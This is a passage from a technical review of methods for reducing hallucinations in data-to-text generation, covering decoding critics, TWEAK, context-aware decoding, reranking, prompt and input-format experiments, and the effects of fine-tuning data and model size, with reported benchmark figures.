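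A published example suggests why the generator's own mistakes made poor training material. In the data, the ship A-Rosa Luna is 125,800 millimetres long, and one of the "wrong" texts is "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m". The statement is true, but the method labels it as an error because the human writer mentioned the engine first. A critic trained on such examples probably learns to reject correct text that is worded differently.

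The automatic results match the annotators' judgments on the general effect but not on which critic is best. On the entailment check by Dušek and Kasner, the score rose from 84.1 percent without a critic to 86.8 percent with the critic trained on random words and sentences. This was the highest score of the five, though this critic also had the most omissions. The gains also appeared with beam search, where the same critic raised the score from 85.2 to 89.8 percent, so the critic does more than make up for the weakness of greedy search.

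Results varied more on OpenDialKG, a set of dialogues paired with triples. The critic trained on random words raised the entailment score from 74.8 to 79.6 percent. The critic trained on likely words from a model that was not given the data lowered the score to 71.3 percent, although it had done well on WebNLG. A developer would have to test a critic on each new kind of data.

### Checking where a sentence is heading

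A critic that reads only the text so far has no reason to object to "Brook finished", even if the model is about to add "alone in second place". Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023), in *Think While You Write*, therefore let the model complete the text provisionally before choosing each word. Their method, TWEAK, treats the text so far and its likely continuation as two hypotheses and checks both against the input:

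score = log P(text so far | data) + α × [w × h(data, text so far) + (1 − w) × h(data, continuation)]

Here h is a verifier's estimate of how well the data support a hypothesis, and α sets the verifier's influence. The weight w is the share of the text already written, so the continuation counts most at the beginning.

Qiu and colleagues tried two verifiers. One is a general NLI classifier, which reads all the triples as a single premise. The other compares each triple separately with each hypothesis. They trained this second verifier on 18,102 pairs of correct and altered WebNLG descriptions. A language model produced the altered descriptions by changing one triple and editing the text to match. For the triple (Ireland, largest city, Dublin), an altered description says that Dublin is Ireland's national capital. This is true, but the verifier learns to reject it because the triple does not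 support it.

TWEAK can correct errors in the direction of a relation. In one case, beam search made Costa Crociere the parent company of Carnival Corporation, when Carnival is the parent in the data. TWEAK stated the relation correctly with either verifier.

The table gives each method's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, followed by its BLEU score. The NLI column shows the version that checks both hypotheses. The purpose-trained verifier was trained on WebNLG but not on TekGen or GenWiki, two other collections of triples and text.

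| Data and generator | Greedy search | Beam search | TWEAK, NLI verifier | TWEAK, purpose-trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, BART | 27.7 / 51.3 | 28.9 / 54.2 | 30.5 / 51.6 | 31.3 / 53.1 |
| WebNLG, T5 | 30.1 / 57.7 | 31.3 / 58.9 | 32.7 / 51.7 | 33.3 / 57.3 |
| TekGen, BART | 9.4 / 22.4 | 11.6 / 21.3 | 15.2 / 17.6 | 13.2 / 19.3 |
| TekGen, T5 | 9.1 / 21.1 | 11.6 / 21.4 | 15.9 / 10.7 | 13.4 / 21.5 |
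| GenWiki, BART | 13.7 / 30.3 | 14.2 / 37.5 | 19.5 / 25.5 | 15.7 / 29.5 |
| GenWiki, T5 | 14.2 / 30.5 | 14.7 / 37.3 | 29.6 / 11.5 | 17.5 / 30.6 |

On familiar data, the purpose-trained verifier gave the highest FactKB scores and lowered BLEU only slightly. On unfamiliar data, the NLI verifier raised FactKB more, but BLEU sometimes fell sharply, in one case from 37.3 to 11.5. A more faithful text may well score lower on BLEU because its wording differs from the human text, but this fall is probably too large for that to be the only reason.

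FactKB may also be unreliable on this kind of text. With BART and the purpose-trained verifier, its average score was 18 for texts about a single triple and 43 for texts about five to seven triples. Longer inputs offer more opportunities for error, so a good measure of faithfulness would be unlikely to more than double on them. FactKB has a good record on news summaries, but here its scores seem to rise with something besides faithfulness, perhaps length.

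Human judgement supports TWEAK more weakly than FactKB does. Graders compared T5's outputs from TWEAK and beam search side by side for 127 WebNLG inputs. The table shows how often they preferred TWEAK, leaving out pairs they considered similar.

| Verifier | Faithfulness | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 56% | 57% | 36% |
| Purpose-trained | 59% | 56% | 46% |

56 to 59 percent is close to an even split, given that each figure is based on at most 127 inputs. TWEAK did not become more faithful by leaving facts out, since graders also slightly preferred it for completeness. The loss of readability with the NLI verifier is clearer.

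TWEAK also requires a lot of computation. For a 25-token sentence, completing four candidates at every step would generate about 1,200 extra tokens, and the verifier must run as well. The purpose-trained verifier reduces the computation needed for verification because it processes the facts and both hypotheses at once.

### Comparing the model with and without its input

Context-aware decoding needs no second model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compute the next-word probabilities twice, once with the input and once without it, and favor the words that the input makes more likely:

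new p(w) ∝ p(w | with input) × [p(w | with input) / p(w | without input)]^α

If the model had learned to associate Arden with five defeats, it might give "five" a probability of 0.50 and "four" 0.10 without the table. With the table, the probabilities are still 0.40 and 0.35. For α = 0.5, the new weights are 0.40 × (0.40/0.50)^0.5 = 0.36 for "five" and 0.35 × (0.35/0.10)^0.5 = 0.65 for "four". The correct word, "four", now has the higher weight because the table raised its probability and lowered that of "five".

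The same calculation does not help if the model has misread the table. Suppose the model has learned nothing about Arden and gives each number a probability of 0.10 without the table. The weights are then 0.80 for "five" and 0.65 for "four", which increases the lead of the wrong word, "five". Context-aware decoding therefore suits cases in which learned facts override the input. Altered facts had only a modest effect in the experiments with counterfactual triples, so there may be few such cases to correct in data-to-text generation.

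Shi and colleagues tested the method on news summaries, questions about text passages and proverbs with changed endings, but not on tables or graphs. It worked best where the input conflicted with the model's memory. On passages with the answers swapped, LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 37.7 percent of the time with the method, up from 9.6 percent without it. On the original passages, the accuracy of FLAN-T5 11B fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent, so the method can harm a model that already uses its input well.

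*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) applies decoding changes of this type to data-to-text generation and reports that such methods "struggle to improve" on ordinary fine-tuning in specialised tasks like this one. This may be because fine-tuning has already taught the model to rely on its input, which leaves less learned knowledge to subtract. Researchers are still developing the idea, for example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

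### Avoiding words the model is unsure of

Another approach is to measure how well the model can justify each word and to avoid words with little support. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, calculate a confidence score for the word at position t:

C = A + (1 − A) × P_B

A measures how much the model draws on the input when it writes the word. P_B is the word's probability according to a second language model that learns only the common phrases of the genre. A word such as "born" needs no support from the table, so its score C can be high even if A is low. For instance, if A = 0.3 and P_B = 0.9, C is 0.93. An occupation with A = 0.3 and P_B = 0.05 scores only 0.34, which suggests that the model has made it up.

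The method requires a modified model and new training, so it is only partly a decoding method. Tian and colleagues tested it on tables and graphs. The main test used WikiBio, which pairs the information boxes of Wikipedia biographies with their opening sentences. Annotators judged 500 outputs per system and accepted a statement if either the table or the human-written text supported it. For one generator, the share of faithful sentences rose from 79.6 to 86.8 percent. Coverage of the table fell slightly, from 39.4 to 37.8 percent. BLEU fell from 41.1 to 38.1, so BLEU alone would not have shown the improvement in faithfulness.

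The only results reported for the WebNLG graphs are measures of overlap with human-written texts, which hardly changed. They show that the method did not harm the wording, but not whether it reduced hallucination.

One WikiBio output shows how a model can become more faithful by writing less. The table about Frank Lino, a member of a New York crime family, mentions an FBI surveillance photo. The ordinary model called Lino a criminal defense attorney. The confident one ended the sentence with "is an American", which avoided the false claim but put nothing useful in its place.

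Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, measured this trade-off on ToTTo tables. They trained five copies of a small model and subtracted a penalty from the beam search score when the copies disagreed:

score = log p(text | table) − λ × u

For each word, the disagreement is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the copies' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If three copies each give 98 percent probability to a different word, the disagreement is about 0.99. If all three divide their probability equally among the same three words, the disagreement is zero because their predictions are identical. People then rated 100 texts for each value of λ.

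| λ | Faithful | Fluent | Covers less than the human text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 92% | 34% | 40.1 |
| 10 | 84% | 83% | 41% | 33.6 |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 52% | 27.4 |

A moderate penalty raised faithfulness by five points and lowered fluency by nine. With the larger penalty, almost all of the gain in faithfulness disappeared, and more than half the texts covered less than the human-written one. The penalty removes whatever the copies differ on, whether or not it is true. It removed a garbled reference to the actress Janet Gaynor's film from a sentence about her. The larger penalty also removed a correct mention of the 2008 Summer Olympics from a sentence about an athlete named Barrows, who scored 164 points there.

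Faithfulness can improve without more omissions. Tian and colleagues also let a second generator write a blank in place of a doubtful word and continue, then deleted the blanks at the end. Faithfulness rose from 75.6 to 79.4 percent, and coverage stayed about the same, at 38.7 percent compared with 38.4. The gain was smaller than for the generator that tended to stop early.

*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (2021) addresses omissions by searching for texts that contain required words from the input. With a GPT-2 model trained on very few restaurant descriptions, it outperformed earlier methods of this kind. However, the false sentence "Elm won 16 matches" would satisfy a requirement to mention Elm and the number 16.

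### Choosing among finished texts

A developer can also use reranking, in which the model generates several complete texts and a checker chooses one. Suppose 30 percent of a model's texts contain an error, and a checker accepts 90 percent of correct texts and 20 percent of faulty ones. Of the accepted texts, 0.06/(0.06 + 0.63), or about 9 percent, would contain an error. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because texts from one beam search are often nearly identical. If the model has misread a cell, all the candidates may repeat the mistake.

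A checker can see what is missing from a finished text, but a critic that works word by word has little basis for judging omissions until the end, because every unfinished text omits something. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) trained a classifier to label complete texts as accurate or as containing an omission, a repetition, a hallucination or a wrong value. They created the faulty examples automatically, for instance by deleting the shortest sentence or swapping two values. Their system, DataTuner, generates five candidates with GPT-2 and ranks those labelled accurate above the others.

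The table compares the share of accurate texts before and after reranking, first according to the classifier and then according to crowdworkers.

| Data | Classifier | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 81.4% → 91.7% | 80.0% → 84.0% |
| Graphs of sentence meaning | 70.5% → 81.8% | 77.3% → 78.0% |
| Video game dialogue | 92.8% → 97.2% | 82.7% → 86.0% |
| Restaurant descriptions | 99.0% → 99.3% | 90.7% → 92.0% |

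The classifier's figures exaggerate the benefit because it graded texts it had selected. If it wrongly accepts a text, the same mistake raises the text's rank and then the system's score. The crowdworkers' figures all show gains, but each figure comes from 150 texts, so each gain amounts to between one and six texts. Evaluations of a reranker should use a different checker from the one that did the ranking.

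Harkous and colleagues also tried applying the classifier at every step and found negligible gains in accuracy. Their classifier was trained on complete texts and was poorly suited to fragments, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results for critic-driven decoding. Lango and Dušek did not compare their critics with reranking, so it remains unclear whether checking each word is worth the extra computation.

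### Tests on newer models

Few tests published in 2025 and 2026 apply these methods to current models and structured data, and no one seems to have repeated the critic or TWEAK experiments recently. In *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding, many of the methods for reducing hallucination are for models that describe images. Tests on other tasks suggest that a method that helps one model may not help another. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) compared four decoding strategies on nine models that wrote code and sometimes named software packages that do not exist. DoLa, an established method, helped some of the models but did worse than greedy search on Qwen2.5-Coder.

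Diffusion language models make a more radical change by not writing from left to right. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. In a sentence like "Arden won four more matches than Brook", such a model could choose "Brook" before "four". *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) tested these models on ToTTo. Human annotators judged 47 percent of 30 texts from LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, to be faithful. LLaDA usually stayed on topic but often put in the wrong person or place, whereas GPT-2 strayed from the table in 40 percent of its texts. The comparison is weak evidence about diffusion itself, since the largest left-to-right model had only 1.3 billion parameters and the annotators did not count omissions.

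Limited access to the newest models makes some decoding methods hard to test on them. Critics, TWEAK and context-aware decoding change the word probabilities during generation, which users of commercial models often cannot do. Reranking needs only the finished texts, so a developer can use it with any model, but has to generate and check several texts for each one that readers see.

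## Experiments with prompts and input formatting

Changing the prompt is the simplest way to try to reduce errors, because it can be done with any language model, including commercial ones. A prompt for data-to-text generation contains the linearised data and an instruction. Researchers may also add worked examples or ask the model to reason, plan or check its work before it gives the final text. They often change several of these parts at once, so it can be hard to tell which change helped.

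### The data shown to the model

While developing QUINTD, Kasner and Dušek tried their inputs on a separate set of 500 records and adjusted the inputs when the outputs looked wrong. The models often mentioned identifiers, timestamps and file names just because the record contained them, so the researchers removed irrelevant fields by hand. They also added units to the data because the models guessed missing ones. The models usually got Celsius right, but a wind speed of 10 could mean kilometres per hour or metres per second. Field names such as "homeTeam" needed no explanation.

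Adding units should prevent one kind of unsupported addition, and removing fields should keep the text relevant. However, Kasner and Dušek made these observations during development and did not report error counts before and after each change, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also fixed several software bugs, including one that cut off part of the input. Missing input rows can cause omissions in the text, so a developer who finds unexplained omissions should first check that the whole table reached the model.

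Song, Soto Martinez and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding information to the input in *Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs*. They gave WebNLG graphs with English names to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and asked for text in Russian, varying only the extra information.

| Information added to the graph | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5 |
| Russian names from Wikidata | 23.5 |
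| Descriptions of the properties | 21.5 |
| Descriptions of the properties and entities | 19.0 |

Adding the Russian names raised the BLEU score, while adding long descriptions left it unchanged or lowered it. This fits Kasner and Dušek's impression that readable names are enough. But BLEU rises whenever a name matches the spelling in the human-written text, so the table doesn't show whether the model made fewer contradictions, additions or omissions.

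*Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation* (Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt containing Russian names from Wikidata with one containing related sentences from the Russian Wikipedia. Both used Llama 3.1 8B and the same way of choosing examples. Three annotators ranked the texts by how closely they matched the graph, counting additions and omissions together. On 100 graphs unlike the training examples, the prompt with names scored 0.54 out of 1 for faithfulness, and the one with Wikipedia sentences scored 0.49. The prompt with Wikipedia sentences scored higher for fluency, at 0.52 compared with 0.49.

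The difference in faithfulness came entirely from the 50 newly collected graphs, where the scores were 0.61 and 0.50. On the other 50, the Wikipedia version was slightly ahead. This result only weakly supports the expectation that extra sentences cause additions because they contain facts that are not in the graph.

Several studies from 2026 compare formats such as JSON, HTML and Markdown while keeping the model and the table the same. They have models answer questions about tables, not write reports from them, so they measure misreading but not whether a model adds or omits information. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables, most models did best with HTML, while Llama models did best with Markdown. The differences were mostly small. Qwen2.5-32B answered 85.6 percent of the questions correctly with HTML and 83.6 percent with either JSON or Markdown. Llama 3.3 70B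 reached 80.2 percent with Markdown and 80.0 percent with JSON.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 agents that searched a large collection of documents. Seven gave more correct answers with HTML, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with a form of Markdown. Both studies suggest that models perform better with the formats most common in their training data.

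The position of the column names may matter too. JSON slightly outperformed Markdown and LaTeX in *TABQAWORLD* (2026), which attributes this to JSON repeating the column names in every row. This explanation is plausible, but the attention measurements behind it don't establish a cause.

Repeating the headings also makes the input longer. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), Markdown needed 8 to 17 percent fewer tokens than HTML, and accuracy with Markdown ranged from 0.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher. But Markdown flattens headings that span several columns.

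No format is best everywhere. *LTEM* (2026) compares six formats with five models and finds that the ranking of formats varies by dataset. LaTeX also caused many more invalid responses than the other formats. Developers therefore have to test formats on their own model and tables, and should expect a gain of a few points at most. None of these comparisons includes knowledge graph triples.

### The instruction

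Most of the texts that open models generated from QUINTD-1 contained errors, even though the prompt included an instruction not to add anything. The instruction may have helped somewhat, but Kasner and Dušek did not report a run without it. Newer models seem to add less. In 2026, Song and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count the errors in Qwen3 32B's descriptions of Wikidata entities. It found 0.53 errors per text, and more than half of these (0.28 per text) were statements that could not be confirmed from the data.

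In *OMNIA* (2026), a study of knowledge graph completion, a specific prompt worked much better than a simple one. A language model had to turn each of 500 triples into a sentence so that a later step could check whether it was true. Some triples were false, and the model sometimes "corrected" them. Given the triple (Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961), a model might write that Lady Gaga was not born in 1961. With the simple prompt, 38 sentences changed the meaning of their triples. The specific prompt told the model to express each triple as it was, true or not, and to avoid negative constructions. With that prompt, all 500 sentences were faithful to their triples.

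The data stayed the same in this comparison, and the drop in contradictions is too large to be chance. But each input had only one triple, so the model had little opportunity to omit or mix up facts. The prompt also described the exact mistake the model tended to make. The instruction "Do not add any extra information" is vaguer, and a model may not treat a plausible detail as extra.

Some recent prompts address each kind of error separately. The prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) forbids additions, omissions and inferences, and requires the model to preserve every number and date. These rules suit WebNLG, where the text should only restate the triples. For the league table, however, a ban on inference would exclude what is probably the most useful sentence in the report, "Arden leads the league".

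Instructions can also be too difficult for a model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, told models which type of inference to use in each statement, such as a count or a ranking. Of the models tested, all now obsolete, only GPT-4 could follow the instruction and still write faithful statements, according to automatic measures.

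### A prompt built in stages

Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov (2025), in *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation using Large Language Models*, describe how they built a prompt for WebNLG step by step. They started with "Translate from graph to text", which produced many hallucinations. Next they told the model to describe all nodes and edges of the graph and to use only information in it. Then they added a few worked examples. The final prompt also told the model to:

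- go through the triples one by one, showing each triple before describing it
- check that the description used all the words of the triple
- validate each written fact and silently correct any mistake.

In one published example of the early stages, the graph has two triples, which give Nie Haisheng's birth date and his occupation, fighter pilot. With the simple prompt, Llama 3 8B added that "he is a professional aviator". With the second, stricter prompt, it stated only the two facts. GPT-4o wrote the same sentence with both prompts.

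The full results compare only the first and last prompts, using AlignScore, a trained model that estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 whether one text supports everything in another.

| Model | Simple prompt | Final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.896 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.883 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.951 |

The final prompt more than halved GPT-4o's gap to a perfect score but hardly helped Llama. Each row compares the same model on the same test set, so the gains for the other three models probably come from the prompt. However, the instruction, examples and steps all changed, and no figures show how much each contributed. AlignScore measures contradictions and additions together. As Iarosh and colleagues define it, a text that leaves out half the graph could still get a perfect score, so the results don't show whether omissions fell.

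The researchers also compared the prompted models with two systems trained for the task. GAP scored 0.780, and P², the top system in the 2020 WebNLG competition, scored 0.151. The P² score seems too low, because its texts in the published examples are mostly right, with one missing fact or an error such as naming a film's composer as its writer. The score may reflect a technical problem, in which case the comparison greatly exaggerates the advantage of prompting.

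Their error analysis found that P² had difficulty with two kinds of graphs. It scored 24 percent lower on graphs in which one subject has several values for the same property, such as an album with two record labels. Its score also fell by more than half on graphs with seven triples, while the language models' scores were stable. The language models' texts could still contain errors, however. In an example meant to show the strength of the prompted models, Gemma 2 wrote, "The music was composed by Nicholas Brodszky and edited by Alan Jaggs", but Jaggs edited the film, not the music.

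Results for newer models partly support the claim of stability. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), two LLM judges checked WebNLG texts for faithfulness. The table shows the share of texts that each judge flagged.

| Input triples | Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek judge | Gemma 4 31B, GLM judge | GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek judge | GPT-5 mini, GLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
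| 3 | 6.0% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 11.3% | 3.4% |

Longer inputs led to more faulty texts, but they also contain more facts to get wrong. If GPT-5 mini had an independent 3.7 percent chance of an error on each triple, about 17 percent (1 − 0.963⁵) of its five-triple texts would be faulty. The DeepSeek judge flagged only 11.3 percent, so the risk per fact did not grow. However, the judges differ by a factor of three on some of these figures, and switching judges changes the results more than switching between these two models.

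### Worked examples

Examples in a prompt show a model the length, style and level of detail that the user wants, but they can also introduce new errors. Kasner and Dušek's inputs were too long to leave room for a complete example with both data and text. When they included only the text, the models mentioned entities from the example in reports about other data. If the prompt for the league table included a report about last season's champions, Foxton, the model might write about Foxton instead of Arden. An example without its data doesn't show that the names should come from the input. Kasner and Dušek abandoned the idea without counting how often these errors occurred.

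When inputs are short, developers can include complete examples in the prompt and choose ones that resemble each new input. *Team SaarLST at the GEM'24 D2T Task*, by Jobanputra and Demberg, describes a competition system that chooses them with simple rules. The system keeps an index of the properties in the WebNLG training data and, for each input, retrieves the examples that share the most properties and have a similar number of triples. If the input gives a person's birth date, birthplace and occupation, the system looks for an example with those same properties. The model, usually Mixtral, can then use the example's wording for each property and only has to put in the new values.

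Jobanputra and Demberg attribute SaarLST's high human ratings to its retrieved examples and suggest that these examples may matter more than the choice of model. But the competition compared whole systems with different models, prompts and training, so it can't isolate the effect of retrieval. Jobanputra and Demberg also suggest that matched examples help a model follow counterfactual input, but DipInfo-UniTo had better ratings for additions on those inputs.

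Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *DCU-NLG-PBN at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task*, tested different choices of examples with the same model and the same WebNLG inputs. The table gives BLEU scores for two models that are now obsolete.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 22.0 |
| The same examples for every input | 36.9 | 26.0 |
| Matched by number of triples | 36.3 | 18.6 |
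| Matched by properties | 38.8 | 16.5 |
| Matched by both | 40.2 | 22.3 |

Mistral scored much higher with any examples than with none, and matching the examples by both criteria added three more points. Falcon scored lower with matched examples than with fixed ones.

BLEU is a poor guide to faithfulness here. Lorandi and Belz report that SaarLST had the lowest BLEU score of the seven English systems in the competition, 39.9, despite its high human ratings. Their own trained system had the highest, 52.3, but received lower human ratings than SaarLST for both omissions and additions. The gains for Mistral may therefore come mostly from imitating the style of the WebNLG writers.

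The language of the examples can matter more than how closely they match the input. In the nine-language study, Song and colleagues found that choosing examples with similar properties raised BLEU for Russian by only 0.6 points compared with random examples. When the input already contained Russian names, replacing matched English examples with matched Russian ones raised BLEU from 24.1 to 29.3.

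Nikiforovskaya and colleagues also tested matched Russian examples on five sets of graphs that differed from the WebNLG training data. On three of them, the scores were no better than with random English examples. The largest gain, from 8.0 to 20.5, was on a set whose reference texts the researchers had made by correcting the output of the prompt with matched examples, so the comparison favored that prompt.

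Song and colleagues compared prompting with smaller trained systems that relied on machine translation, and noticed that the trained systems often left out triples with rare properties or technical names. Given six facts about magnesium oxide, one trained system omitted two, but the prompted model expressed all six. The prompted models had tens of billions of parameters and the trained ones hundreds of millions, so size may explain the difference better than the examples in the prompt do. The prompted models also left out facts in Spanish.

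### Reasoning, planning and revision

Asking a model to reason step by step should help most with logical errors, because the model can do the arithmetic before it writes a statement. Zhao and colleagues tested this on LogicNLG tables, using prompts with two examples each. They compared direct prompting, where the model gave only its statements, with chain-of-thought prompting, where it wrote out its reasoning first. People then judged whether the table supported each statement.

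| Model | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 73% |
| Llama 2 70B | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 92% |

All three models improved by only two to four percentage points. GPT-4 reached 90 percent with no examples and no request to reason, so the more elaborate prompt helped it very little. The judgements don't distinguish false comparisons from miscopied cells. Each statement stands alone, so omissions don't arise.

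The automatic scores are less consistent. With reasoning, the share of statements that TAPEX classified as supported rose from 52 to 69 percent for Llama 2 but fell from 65 to 62 percent for Vicuna, although people thought Vicuna had improved slightly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither reasoning nor additional examples always helps when a model chooses what to state. Both helped more when the model answered a user's question about the table.

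For tasks that only restate facts, extra steps can lower the scores. In one method, the model writes a sentence for each triple and then combines the sentences. When Song and colleagues tried this for Russian, keeping the model and graphs the same, BLEU fell from 21.5 to 19.5 with two separate prompts and to 20.7 with a single prompt. Nikiforovskaya and colleagues found that scores fell on five of their six test sets but doubled on the sixth, apparently because its reference texts have simple sentences that need little merging.

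These results don't show that the method causes more content errors. Writing one sentence per fact might well prevent omissions but make the text choppy, and BLEU would penalise the choppiness without rewarding the completeness. The final prompt of Iarosh and colleagues also makes the model mark off each triple, and it produced good AlignScores, but AlignScore doesn't count omissions either. These experiments therefore don't test the most obvious benefit of listing facts, which is fewer omissions.

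The evidence on planning is even more indirect, because it comes from older trained systems. P² uses a separate network to put the triples in a sensible order before it writes, but it still confused a composer with a writer and left out one of a person's two places of residence. Another system in Zhao and colleagues' study first writes a template with the logical structure of the statement and then fills in the names and numbers. People judged only 54 percent of its statements faithful, the lowest share of any system they rated. These errors show that a plan doesn't guarantee that the right value is in the right place. Both systems use small models, though, so the errors don't prove that planning is useless.

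Revision can greatly improve generated statements if the model revising them is strong enough. Zhao and colleagues gave statements from four small trained systems to larger models. Each larger model explained whether the source table supported a statement, described how to correct it and wrote a new version. The table shows the percentage of statements that TAPEX classified as supported.

| System that wrote the statements | Original | Edited by Llama 2 70B | Edited by GPT-3.5 | Edited by GPT-4 |
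|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-C2F | 44 | 50 | 68 | 82 |
| R2D2 | 61 | 60 | 74 | 89 |
| PLOG | 70 | 66 | 67 | 86 |
| LoFT | 61 | 64 | 66 | 86 |

GPT-4 improved every system's statements, but Llama 2 made two of the four sets worse, and GPT-3.5 made one worse. A weak reviser can evidently replace true statements with false ones. When the GPT models wrote their own statements from the tables, 91 percent of GPT-4's and 79 percent of GPT-3.5's passed the same check. Each rate was higher than for any set the same model had edited. A developer with access to the stronger model would have done better to have it write the statements than correct them.

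A different model wrote the original statements, so this was not self-revision, in which a model may repeat its own misreading. The scores also can't show whether the editors kept the original inference or replaced a difficult statement with an easier one.

Reasoning models take such steps unprompted. In *TeleTables*, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B answered 92.0 percent of the questions correctly with HTML tables, compared with 85.6 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, an older model of about the same size. This suggests that reasoning helps models read tables, but the two models also differ in their training data. The advantage is less clear for restating triples. In the 2026 WebNLG study, neither judge consistently found fewer faulty texts from GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, than from Gemma 4.

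Extra steps also use up tokens, which is why reasoning models sometimes wrote no statements in the STAT-TO-TEXT experiment. To find out whether the steps are worth the extra tokens, researchers would have to run the same model with and without reasoning on the same tables and count each kind of error separately, which none of these comparisons does.

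## Training data, fine-tuning and programs written by models

Prompts and decoding methods leave the model unchanged. Developers who can train a model can instead change its training data, for example by cleaning the human-written texts or replacing them with texts from a larger model. They can also have a model write a program that produces all the texts, so that no language model runs when a user requests a report.

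### How reference texts teach a model to invent

Fine-tuning adjusts a model so that it gives high probability to the reference text for each input. Formally, it minimises

loss = −Σ ln p(reference text | data)

over all the training pairs. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the data support the text. Suppose that 30 percent of the season reports in a training set open by naming the leading team's coach, although none of the tables mentions coaches. The model can't tell from a table which reports will do this, so the loss is lowest when it gives the words "Under coach" a probability of about 0.3 at the start. A name has to follow, and since the table doesn't contain one, the model falls back on names that were likely in its training data. With sampling, about three in ten reports on new tables would then name a coach without any basis in the table. Greedy search would avoid the phrase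 if another opening were more common, but would use it every time if most training reports began that way.

*Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) gives several reasons why reference texts diverge from their data. Dataset builders often take the data and the text from different sources, annotators add background knowledge, and data tend to be more compact and specific than prose. In WikiTableText, a set of sentences about Wikipedia tables, one reference text includes "scrolling performer" and "fun game", which have no basis in the table. Another contradicts its table by dating population figures from 1881 to 1988.

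The ToTTo annotators removed unsupported phrases by hand. Ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) tried to automate this in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*. They found that the summaries in chart datasets often contain information that is not in the chart, and used an NLI classifier to clean the summaries before training. Human evaluators found significantly fewer hallucinations in the outputs after the cleaning. However, a classifier that cannot compare numbers might reject "sales peaked in 2015" even when the chart supports it, leaving the model with fewer examples of useful inferences.

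The choice of training dataset can greatly affect how many errors a model makes. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B separately on each of three datasets and had each version write about the QUINTD-1 inputs, which came from none of them. One dataset, KELM-Q1, is a filtered set of Wikidata facts with automatically constructed texts. People wrote the texts in the other two, WebNLG and E2E. The table shows how many errors GPT-5.1 found per text.

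| Training data | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| E2E | 0.09 | 0.00 | 3.84 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| KELM-Q1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 5.06 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

The model trained on KELM-Q1 did worst in every domain. This is consistent with noisy training texts causing errors, but KELM-Q1 also has less than half as many examples as either of the other datasets, so noise may not be the only reason. The E2E model had low error counts, but its coverage was also low. On ice hockey, the judge rated its coverage 2.56 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the WebNLG model.

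### Whether larger models are more faithful

A larger model can fit its training texts more closely, which could make it better at expressing the data but also at imitating the unsupported parts of those texts. Mahapatra and Garain studied the effect of model size twice in 2024 and reached opposite conclusions. Both times they fine-tuned the same 12 models, all now obsolete, from five families. The models ranged from a BART model with 0.14 billion parameters to OPT and Llama 2 models with 13 billion. They used five datasets, including WebNLG and E2E.

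In July, Mahapatra and Garain measured faithfulness with BARTScore, which is the probability that a separate BART model assigns to a text when it reads the data, averaged over the n words:

BARTScore = [p(y₁ | data) × p(y₂ | data, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | data, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

They concluded that larger models may be less faithful, and recommended smaller ones for safety-critical uses. BARTScore was lower for the largest model of a family than for the smallest in 16 of 25 comparisons across datasets, higher in six and the same in three. However, the differences are tiny, at most 0.007. For Llama 2 on the restaurant data, the score fell from 0.094 to 0.089. BARTScore also depends on wording, since a text that reuses words from the table is easier to predict than an equally correct paraphrase.

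In November, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) used four other metrics in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*. One applies NLI to pairs of sentences, one compares names, one is AlignScore, and one generates questions from the text and checks the answers. This time the largest model scored higher than the smallest in 90 of 100 comparisons. For T5 on WebNLG, AlignScore rose from 0.55 to 0.72. Six of the ten exceptions were in the Llama 2 family, whose smaller model already scored well.

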